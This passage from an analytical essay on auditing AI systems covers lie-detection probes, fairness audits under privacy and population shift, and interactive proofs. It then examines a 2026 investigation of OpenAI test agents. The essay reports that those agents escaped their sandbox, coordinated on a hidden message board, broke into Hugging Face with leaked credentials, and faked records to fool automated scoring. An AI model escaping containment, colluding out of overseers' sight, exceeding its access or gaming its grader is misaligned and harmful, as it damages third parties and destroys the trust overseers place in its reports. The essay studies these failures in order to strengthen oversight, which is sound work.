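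But the probes often failed on unfamiliar kinds of lie, in which models denied knowing an answer, chose a wrong option in a multiple-choice test, or misdescribed their own character. With full access and 3,000 training transcripts, the most used, the average AUC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new kinds. For Llama and Mistral, it was slightly below 0.50 on the multiple-choice lies. With full access but only 300 transcripts, the average on the new kinds was slightly higher, at 0.70. The probes may have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which were missing when a model lied for another reason. On Llama, the AUC fell least for lies about character, where the instructions could also tell the model to lie.

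Full access also helped more on Mistral than on Gemma. With 3,000 transcripts and a small probe, text alone gave an AUC of 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Full access added 0.21 on Mistral and 0.08 on Gemma.

### From simulated auditors to real ones

The classifiers in the first two audits took only five numbers as input, and all had the same layers. A credit model may use hundreds of variables and have a different structure. The probes learned from more than a thousand similar models for which the researchers knew the right answers. An auditor of one bank would have to build such a collection itself, and the models in it might not resemble the bank's.

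The published curves also somewhat overstate how well a real auditor would do. Each point shows the best of 64 runs on the test data, but an auditor wouldn't know which of its runs was best. For text alone on Mistral, the average AUC was 0.78 and the best was 0.81. The broad differences between the audits are larger than this gap and have plausible explanations, so they are more likely to hold in other settings than any particular number.

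### When the auditor doesn't know who the users are

In the fairness experiment, the auditor drew queries from the same population that the researchers used to calculate the true gap. Real auditors rarely know the population a model serves, and *P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can badly mislead them.

Researchers trained a model on Californian census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then audited it with data from each of the other states. The true gap between men and women was 0.01, but the audits misestimated it by about 0.13 on average, with a tolerance of only 0.2. An auditor using data from Nebraska, South Dakota, Wyoming, North Dakota, Idaho or Utah would have wrongly failed the model. Sampling more people from the same state would not have corrected this, because the error came from the choice of population.

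Suppose a lender's model treats men and women equally if they are existing customers, but approves all men and no women who are new customers. If all the lender's real applicants are existing customers, the gap in approval rates between men and women is zero. An auditor whose test cases include 10 per cent new customers, evenly split between the sexes, will measure a gap of 0.10. In general, if the auditor's population differs from the real one by a share α, the measured gap can be wrong by α.

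Auditors can reduce this bias by combining their data. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 auditors, each with different online comments, who tested whether a language model flagged comments about two religious groups equally often. When the auditors' data were similar, the middle 90 per cent of their estimates of the gap between the two flagging rates spanned 0.14. When their data were very different, those estimates spanned 1.81, out of a possible 2.

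The auditors can keep their records private and share only counts, but they have to add up the counts instead of averaging their gaps. Suppose two advice centres have records of the same lender's decisions:

| | Men approved | Women approved | Gap (men minus women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre A | 80 of 100 | 9 of 10 | −0.10 |
| Centre B | 1 of 10 | 20 of 100 | −0.10 |
| Both together | 81 of 110 | 29 of 110 | 0.47 |

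The average of the two gaps is −0.10, but the gap among all 220 applicants is 0.47 in the other direction. Adding up the counts gives the correct gap for these 220 people, but that figure is correct for all the lender's applicants only if the combined records are representative and both centres report honestly.

### P2NIA: data from the provider

Under P2NIA, the auditor tells the provider which groups to compare and how many records to send. The provider, which already knows who its users are, runs its model on some of its own data. It then protects people's privacy by adding random errors to the records or by generating artificial records with similar statistics. The auditor receives the protected records with the model's predictions and calculates the gap between the groups without querying the model.

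Random errors do little harm to the estimate if the auditor knows how common they are. Suppose the provider reverses each approval or refusal with a probability of one-quarter. If the model approved 60 per cent of a group, the altered records will show 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 55 per cent. The auditor can recover the true rate:

(0.55 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.60

The correction also magnifies sampling error. In this example it roughly doubles the error, so the auditor needs about four times as many records for the same precision.

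The scheme uses differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect what the provider releases. Including or leaving out a person can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy. Reversing a quarter of the answers corresponds to an ε of about 1.1.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested P2NIA on two sets of US census data. Its estimates came close to the true gap with modest numbers of records, while their black-box auditor settled on a wrong value. But that auditor was unusually ill-informed, since it drew each characteristic at random from all possible values, as if every age and occupation were equally common. The main comparison also used an ε of 10, which gives very little protection because the random-error method then reverses only about one yes-or-no answer in 22,000. The estimates were less accurate with stronger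 privacy. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes a similar audit and compares fairness measures on real and artificial records.

P2NIA also assumes that the provider is honest. When the provider creates the audit set, auditors can't follow Godinot and colleagues' proposal to hide it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) raises this objection, and Biswas and colleagues disregard data from platforms because auditors can't verify it. An auditor could at least compare the ages, incomes and locations in the records with a census or a regulator's figures. That might show that the records omit a district, but it wouldn't reveal false predictions.

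### Interactive proofs: work by the owner, checks by the auditor

An auditor could also leave most of the testing to the provider without having to trust the provider. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* describes how a model's owner could prove a claim such as "the model is wrong in 12 per cent of cases".

The auditor will accept a small error in the claim but must catch a larger one. Let g be the difference between these two errors. An auditor working alone must evaluate the model on about 1/g² cases. In an interactive proof, the owner evaluates about 1/g² cases and the auditor about 1/g. If g is 0.01, the owner evaluates about 10,000 cases and the auditor about 100, ignoring constant factors.

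A simple version has three steps:

1. The auditor draws 10,000 cases and sends them to the owner.
2. The owner evaluates the model on all of them and returns the results.
3. The auditor checks that the average fits the claim, then evaluates a few hundred cases itself, chosen at random.

To shift the average by 0.01, the owner must falsify at least 100 of the 10,000 results. Each check then has at least a one in 100 chance of finding a false result, so the chance that 300 checks find one is at least 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The full protocol works the same way but requires the owner to send less data.

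This saves the most time when someone has to judge each case. If a doctor needs ten minutes to decide from a patient's records whether a sepsis alert was correct, 10,000 cases take about 1,670 hours, while 300 cases take 50 hours. The doctors on the two sides won't always agree, but the method still works as long as g is more than twice their average disagreement. If g is 0.05, they can disagree on up to 2.5 per cent of cases.

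The auditor still has to collect all 10,000 cases if they come from a real population. The paper proves that no help from the owner can avoid this unless the rate being checked is close to 0 or 1. If the cases are artificial, the auditor needs to generate only the few hundred it checks. The parties could agree to generate the whole set from the numbers in a future lottery draw, so that neither side could choose convenient cases. The owner would evaluate that set once, and any number of auditors could then check the claim.

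A proof based on artificial cases applies only to the artificial population. If that population differs from the real one by 0.05, the claim can be wrong by a further 0.05. The error can be much larger for a small group. If a group makes up 10 per cent of the population and 2 per cent of all the artificial cases are wrong, all within that group, the group's approval rate can be off by 20 percentage points.

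### Models that change

An interactive proof also requires the model to stay the same. The owner must commit to the model before learning the audit set, and any update needs a new proof. If the owner answers the auditor's queries with a special model that the public never uses, the owner's results will still agree perfectly with the auditor's checks, and the proof will certify that model instead of the deployed one.

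Even an honest owner may have to update its model before an audit is finished. Upstart replaced its model before its monitor had finished analysing the old one. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) points out that a full audit can take months, while markets and customers change. An earlier proposal would have forbidden the owner to change any of the answers it gave in the audit, but this would practically forbid updates.

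In one proposed audit, the owner tells the auditor what kinds of model it might adopt next. The auditor estimates the present model's gap from its answers, then looks for models of those kinds with the same gap. The weaker version of the audit finds one such model, and the stronger version identifies all of them. The owner could then switch to an approved model without another audit, but would need one if its users changed, because the same model can have a different gap in a different population.

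### What the parties could trade

An auditor measuring a fairness gap can drop its demand for access to the model's hidden layers, which the provider most wants to protect. In return, it should ask for many more queries and reliable information about the model's users. This exchange protects the provider's trade secrets with little loss of accuracy in the audit.

An auditor who suspects substituted answers should not give up access to internals in exchange for more queries, because extra queries did not help a probe that saw only predictions. If the provider refuses to reveal any internals, it could offer a hidden audit set with canaries instead. An auditor looking for lies could ask for only one hidden layer and a few thousand transcripts. It should first test this on the model in question, since Mistral's deeper layers were more useful than those of the other models. It should also collect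 several kinds of lie.

The regulator can trade precision for frequency. An owner willing to evaluate 40,000 cases a year could support one audit with a g of 0.005 or four with a g of 0.01. For a credit score that changes every few months, four rougher audits would probably protect borrowers better than one precise audit of a model that the bank soon replaces. The length of an audit is also negotiable. Goyal and colleagues suggest adding it to their framework, and note that outside researchers had six days to investigate a security incident at OpenAI.

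The regulator, not the provider, should decide how much privacy protection the data need. Users have an interest in privacy, but the random errors that protect it also benefit a provider with a large gap by making the gap harder to measure. A provider that insists on a smaller ε should have to supply more records to make up for the lost precision.

The auditor should not give up independent evidence of how the model treats real users, such as decision letters that people have kept, for a larger sample. Without that evidence, the auditor may only be measuring, more precisely, a different model from the one applied to users.

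## General-purpose AI models: the audit terms set in 2026

A credit score or a sepsis alarm makes one kind of prediction, which an auditor can compare with what happened later. A general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, predicts text, and people use it for tasks from drafting letters to writing and running software. No single outcome shows whether it works, so an outside auditor depends heavily on what the company is willing to reveal. In 2026, a serious incident at OpenAI led to an outside investigation with published terms, and six companies promised the White House they would hire auditors.

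### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could exploit security flaws. The test, called ExploitGym, ran them as AI agents, which are programs that use a model to work through a task in many steps. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with one another.

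In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes how they escaped through a flaw in an internal service for storing software. They found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had accidentally exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July, then told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

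California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. These AI agents were taking part in an evaluation, although the computers they broke into were not part of it. Any outside investigation therefore needed OpenAI's consent.

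### Seven questions

OpenAI agreed terms on 29 July with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out those terms and the findings. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free credits to run GPT-5.6 Sol on the evidence.

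The agreement limited them to seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed. It had, because AI agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. The seventh question was useful, but it was also the one most likely to put some of the blame on the test.

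The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

These exclusions mattered because OpenAI had received warnings. According to its account, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to AI agents that were using the storage service as an improvised message board, and the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the service crashed, staff found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI made repairs and restarted such tests on 7 July, and the agents got out again the next day. The company concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, and says that the leaders responsible for handling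 incidents had not understood the significance of the message board.

An outside examiner would want to know why something staff found on 27 June had not reached those leaders by 7 July. The date was within the period under investigation, but the question wasn't among the seven. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to "validate key findings", but as contractors they were not third-party auditors in the stricter sense.

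### What the investigators could verify

OpenAI planned for the three to spend two days at its offices. It invited them back twice because the first datasets had gaps, which brought the total to six days. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts of AI agents' activity, which OpenAI said it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for any AI agent that had used the message board. They already had some of these. Wijk and colleagues write that each return visit substantially deepened their understanding, so a two-day investigation would have produced a considerably worse report.

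Wijk and colleagues also tested whether OpenAI had left out any transcripts. They picked 100 messages from the message board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. If AI agents missing from the transcripts had written a tenth of the messages, about ten of the 100 should have had no match. They concluded that the AI agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. Because OpenAI also supplied the copy of the board, the check could reveal missing transcripts but not missing messages.

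The results were far more detailed than what an outsider could have worked out from OpenAI's initial disclosures. Roughly 1,200 AI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. At least 96 transcripts contained records that agents had faked to try to fool the test's automatic scoring, making it look as if they were running one command while they ran another. The fakes the investigators found were small experiments, but the investigators could not rule out that they had missed better ones. The audited system had itself altered the evidence, whereas in most audits the worry is that the provider has done so.

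Wijk and colleagues could not send queries to the research model, which made up about 95 per cent of the AI agents involved. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not put the model back in the same situation with different instructions to see what would have stopped it. They could request data from OpenAI but could not retrieve it from the company's systems themselves. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

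### OpenAI's right to redact

The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general terms, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. The investigators state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it. One such note marks missing details about how OpenAI trained and used the research model. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI.

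These terms were more generous than those at Upstart, where the monitor could not publish the lender's results on any specific test. But readers can't confirm that the missing parts were unimportant, as a regulator with the unredacted text could, so they still have to rely heavily on the investigators' word.

METR was not paid for the investigation, but it was not fully independent of the company, because it needs the company's permission to investigate again. The prospect of future access can influence an auditor, as the prospect of future business did for the auditors in Gujarat. Nothing in the report suggests that METR softened its findings for this reason, and the report's long account of its own weaknesses is a good sign.

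### The dismissals

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that Korbak was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. Korbak replied that "talking to METR" was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. In a letter, the three said that Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

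OpenAI disputes this, saying that an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not explain what the three had disclosed, so outsiders cannot judge which account is right. A company may well need to punish careless handling of secrets, but doing so may still lead employees to conclude that talking to an evaluator is dangerous.

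The second effect harms audits even if OpenAI's account is correct. Wijk and colleagues relied on researchers who answered questions openly during a busy period. The three said in their letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. An auditor of a large online platform in the EU has a legal right of access to the platform's staff, while METR had only OpenAI's cooperation. A company could reduce the damage by stating in writing, before an investigation starts, what employees may tell investigators and that nobody who stays within those terms will be punished.

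### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, between the investigators' report and the dismissals. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the accord commits each company to adopt internal safety controls, have an "independent external auditor" assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to consider the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a self-regulatory framework.

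The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They now have until 31 December to hire an auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for their controls. By 31 January 2027, they must have minimum internal standards for the controls in place, and each company will "aim to" hold a meeting of its board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

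The controls are partly a response to incidents like the one in July. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that the controls should ensure models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". But the deadline for hiring the auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards they will apply, and the companies will write those standards themselves. A company that sets low standards could therefore pass easily. The EU's platform audits have a similar weakness because the platform supplies the benchmarks, but the auditor can also check those benchmarks against a statute.

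Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls, or agree to a scope that left out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, and outside review of the auditors' work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would gain if accreditation became the norm, but the objection is sound. New York's Local Law 144 at least bars auditors who helped develop the tool or have a financial stake in the employer or provider.

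### What a stricter audit would involve

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published eight months before the accord, proposes answers to most of these questions. More than 40 people wrote it. Some work for organisations with an interest in the demand for audits, including METR, the testing company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, which offers a certification for AI agents.

To protect independence, the paper calls for auditors to disclose their financial relationships and for cooling-off periods when people move between auditors and AI companies. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could do for AI what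 the repeat measurements did in Gujarat, provided that it rechecked some of the work itself as well as reading the paperwork.

The auditors would see far more than OpenAI's investigators did. Depending on the scope, they could examine a model's internal workings, how the company trained it and divides its computing power, and records of management decisions. They could also widen the scope when something unexpected came up and choose their own measures. Under those terms, auditors could have pursued the alert of 27 June.

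| | Hugging Face investigation | White House accord | Proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Mainly one week of AI agents' behaviour at OpenAI | Safety controls at six companies | Models, hardware and management at the leading AI companies |
| Choice of auditor | By agreement between OpenAI, METR and Redwood | Each company hires its own | Standard terms to prevent shopping for a lenient auditor |
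| Payment | None from OpenAI, apart from free credits | By the company | Alternatives to fees from the company, to be explored urgently |
| Access | Transcripts, messages and staff, but not the main model | No level set in the December commitments | In proportion to the scope, including model internals and management records |
| Publication | A public report that OpenAI could redact | Reports go to a board committee, with no date for publishing them | A summary or redacted report for the public, the full report for the board and sometimes regulators |
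| Timing | Six days on site, with a report on 26 August 2026 | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | Regular reviews, with extra ones after serious incidents or major changes |

The paper also defines four levels of confidence that an audit can deserve. The first corresponds to the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as the minimum for advanced AI. The second requires more confidential information and less reliance on the company's own statements, and the paper recommends that the most advanced developers reach it soon. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

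### Auditors that share the model's blind spots

Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading and checked samples of its work by hand, because the roughly 1,300 transcripts were too long for people to read in full. If each had contained a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed 50 hours per transcript and more than 30 working years for all of them. Many were several times longer. Sol was also the model behind about 5 per cent of the AI agents involved in the attack.

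Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which contained mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. It often adopted the point of view of the AI agent whose transcript it was reading, which may have made the agent's conduct look better than it was. Wijk and colleagues did not catch Sol lying about the evidence, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

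Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, explain why an auditor built on the auditee's own model is a poor check even if it is honest. The two tend to miss the same things. Suppose each misses a fault with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The chance that both miss it is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

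If p is 0.2 and the misses are unrelated, both miss the same 4 per cent of faults, so the auditor catches four in five of the faults the first model missed. If ρ is 0.9 instead, both miss the same 18.4 per cent, and the auditor catches only about one in 12 of those the first model missed.

Adding more auditors of the same kind hardly helps. The paper shows that n of them are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent auditors, where ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.9, ten auditors are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Using another company's model should help, but perhaps less than one would hope. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44 by the same formula.

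One proposal is to grade every audit from 0 to 3 on three counts: who controls the auditor, how many components the auditor shares with the system, and who could have tampered with the evidence. The lowest of the three is the overall grade. Logs that the provider controls score 1 for evidence, so the Hugging Face investigation could get no more than 1 overall, however independent the investigators were. That seems too harsh for work that found so much, but the provider's control of the logs is a weakness that using an unpaid auditor can't fix.

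Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent, using a second agent from the same family, would reveal only 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle detect. They derived this figure from assumptions rather than measuring it. They assume that nine in ten of the auditing agent's misses have a cause in common with the system it audits, and that an internal team reports a fault 60 per cent of the time.

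For an investigation like the one at OpenAI, the obvious remedy is to have a different model read a sample of the same transcripts and have people examine the cases where the two models disagree. OpenAI would understandably hesitate to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, so investigators could instead run a model with freely available weights on OpenAI's premises. People would still have to read some transcripts on which the models agreed, because both could have missed the same problem.

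### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have better reasons for secrecy than most of the providers in earlier cases. Goyal and colleagues note that someone who can only send queries to a model may be able to train a cheaper copy on its answers, find ways around its safeguards, or extract some of its training data. That data can include personal information. A complete record of how AI agents broke into Hugging Face would also help anyone who wanted to do it again.

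These reasons justify withholding some information from the public, but they are much weaker grounds for refusing access to a few auditors working in the company's offices. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that companies already share secrets, under strict conditions, with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. It suggests that only part of an audit team should see the most sensitive material, on site and under a non-disclosure agreement.

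Its other suggestion is to have an AI model summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly. This could work for routine documents. But if the company's own model writes the summary, the company could have shaped the evidence, and the model will have the same blind spots as the one under audit. The auditor should at least choose the summarising model and be able to compare a random sample of its summaries with the originals.

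### Where users appear

Hugging Face and the users whose credentials the AI agents had taken were the most directly affected in July. None of the seven questions covered what had happened to them, and the extent of the breach was out of scope. OpenAI reports that it later identified other outside parties whose exposed credentials the agents had used. Those affected had to rely on OpenAI's account of the damage and on what Hugging Face could find in its own records.

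Under the White House accord, the auditor's findings go to the company's directors, who answer to its shareholders. *Frontier AI Auditing* does more for users because it would have auditors examine harm to them, including addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm, and counts them among the readers of the published results. Its main recommendations give users no part in choosing the auditor or the questions.

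Auditing the developer also reveals little about the decisions other organisations make with its model. If a bank uses a general-purpose model to assess loan applications, an auditor could find the developer's security controls excellent without learning that the bank refuses too many young applicants. The bank would need its own audit, and would have to repeat it when the developer updated the model. To make this possible, the developer would have to tell customers about updates in advance and keep the old version available long enough for them to compare it with the new one.

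Companies could give affected people a larger role without waiting for a law. Upstart let two of its critics help choose its monitor. After an incident like the one in July, the developer could let the organisation that its AI agents attacked approve the investigators and add its own questions. Hugging Face would have had good reason to ask about the 27 June alert.
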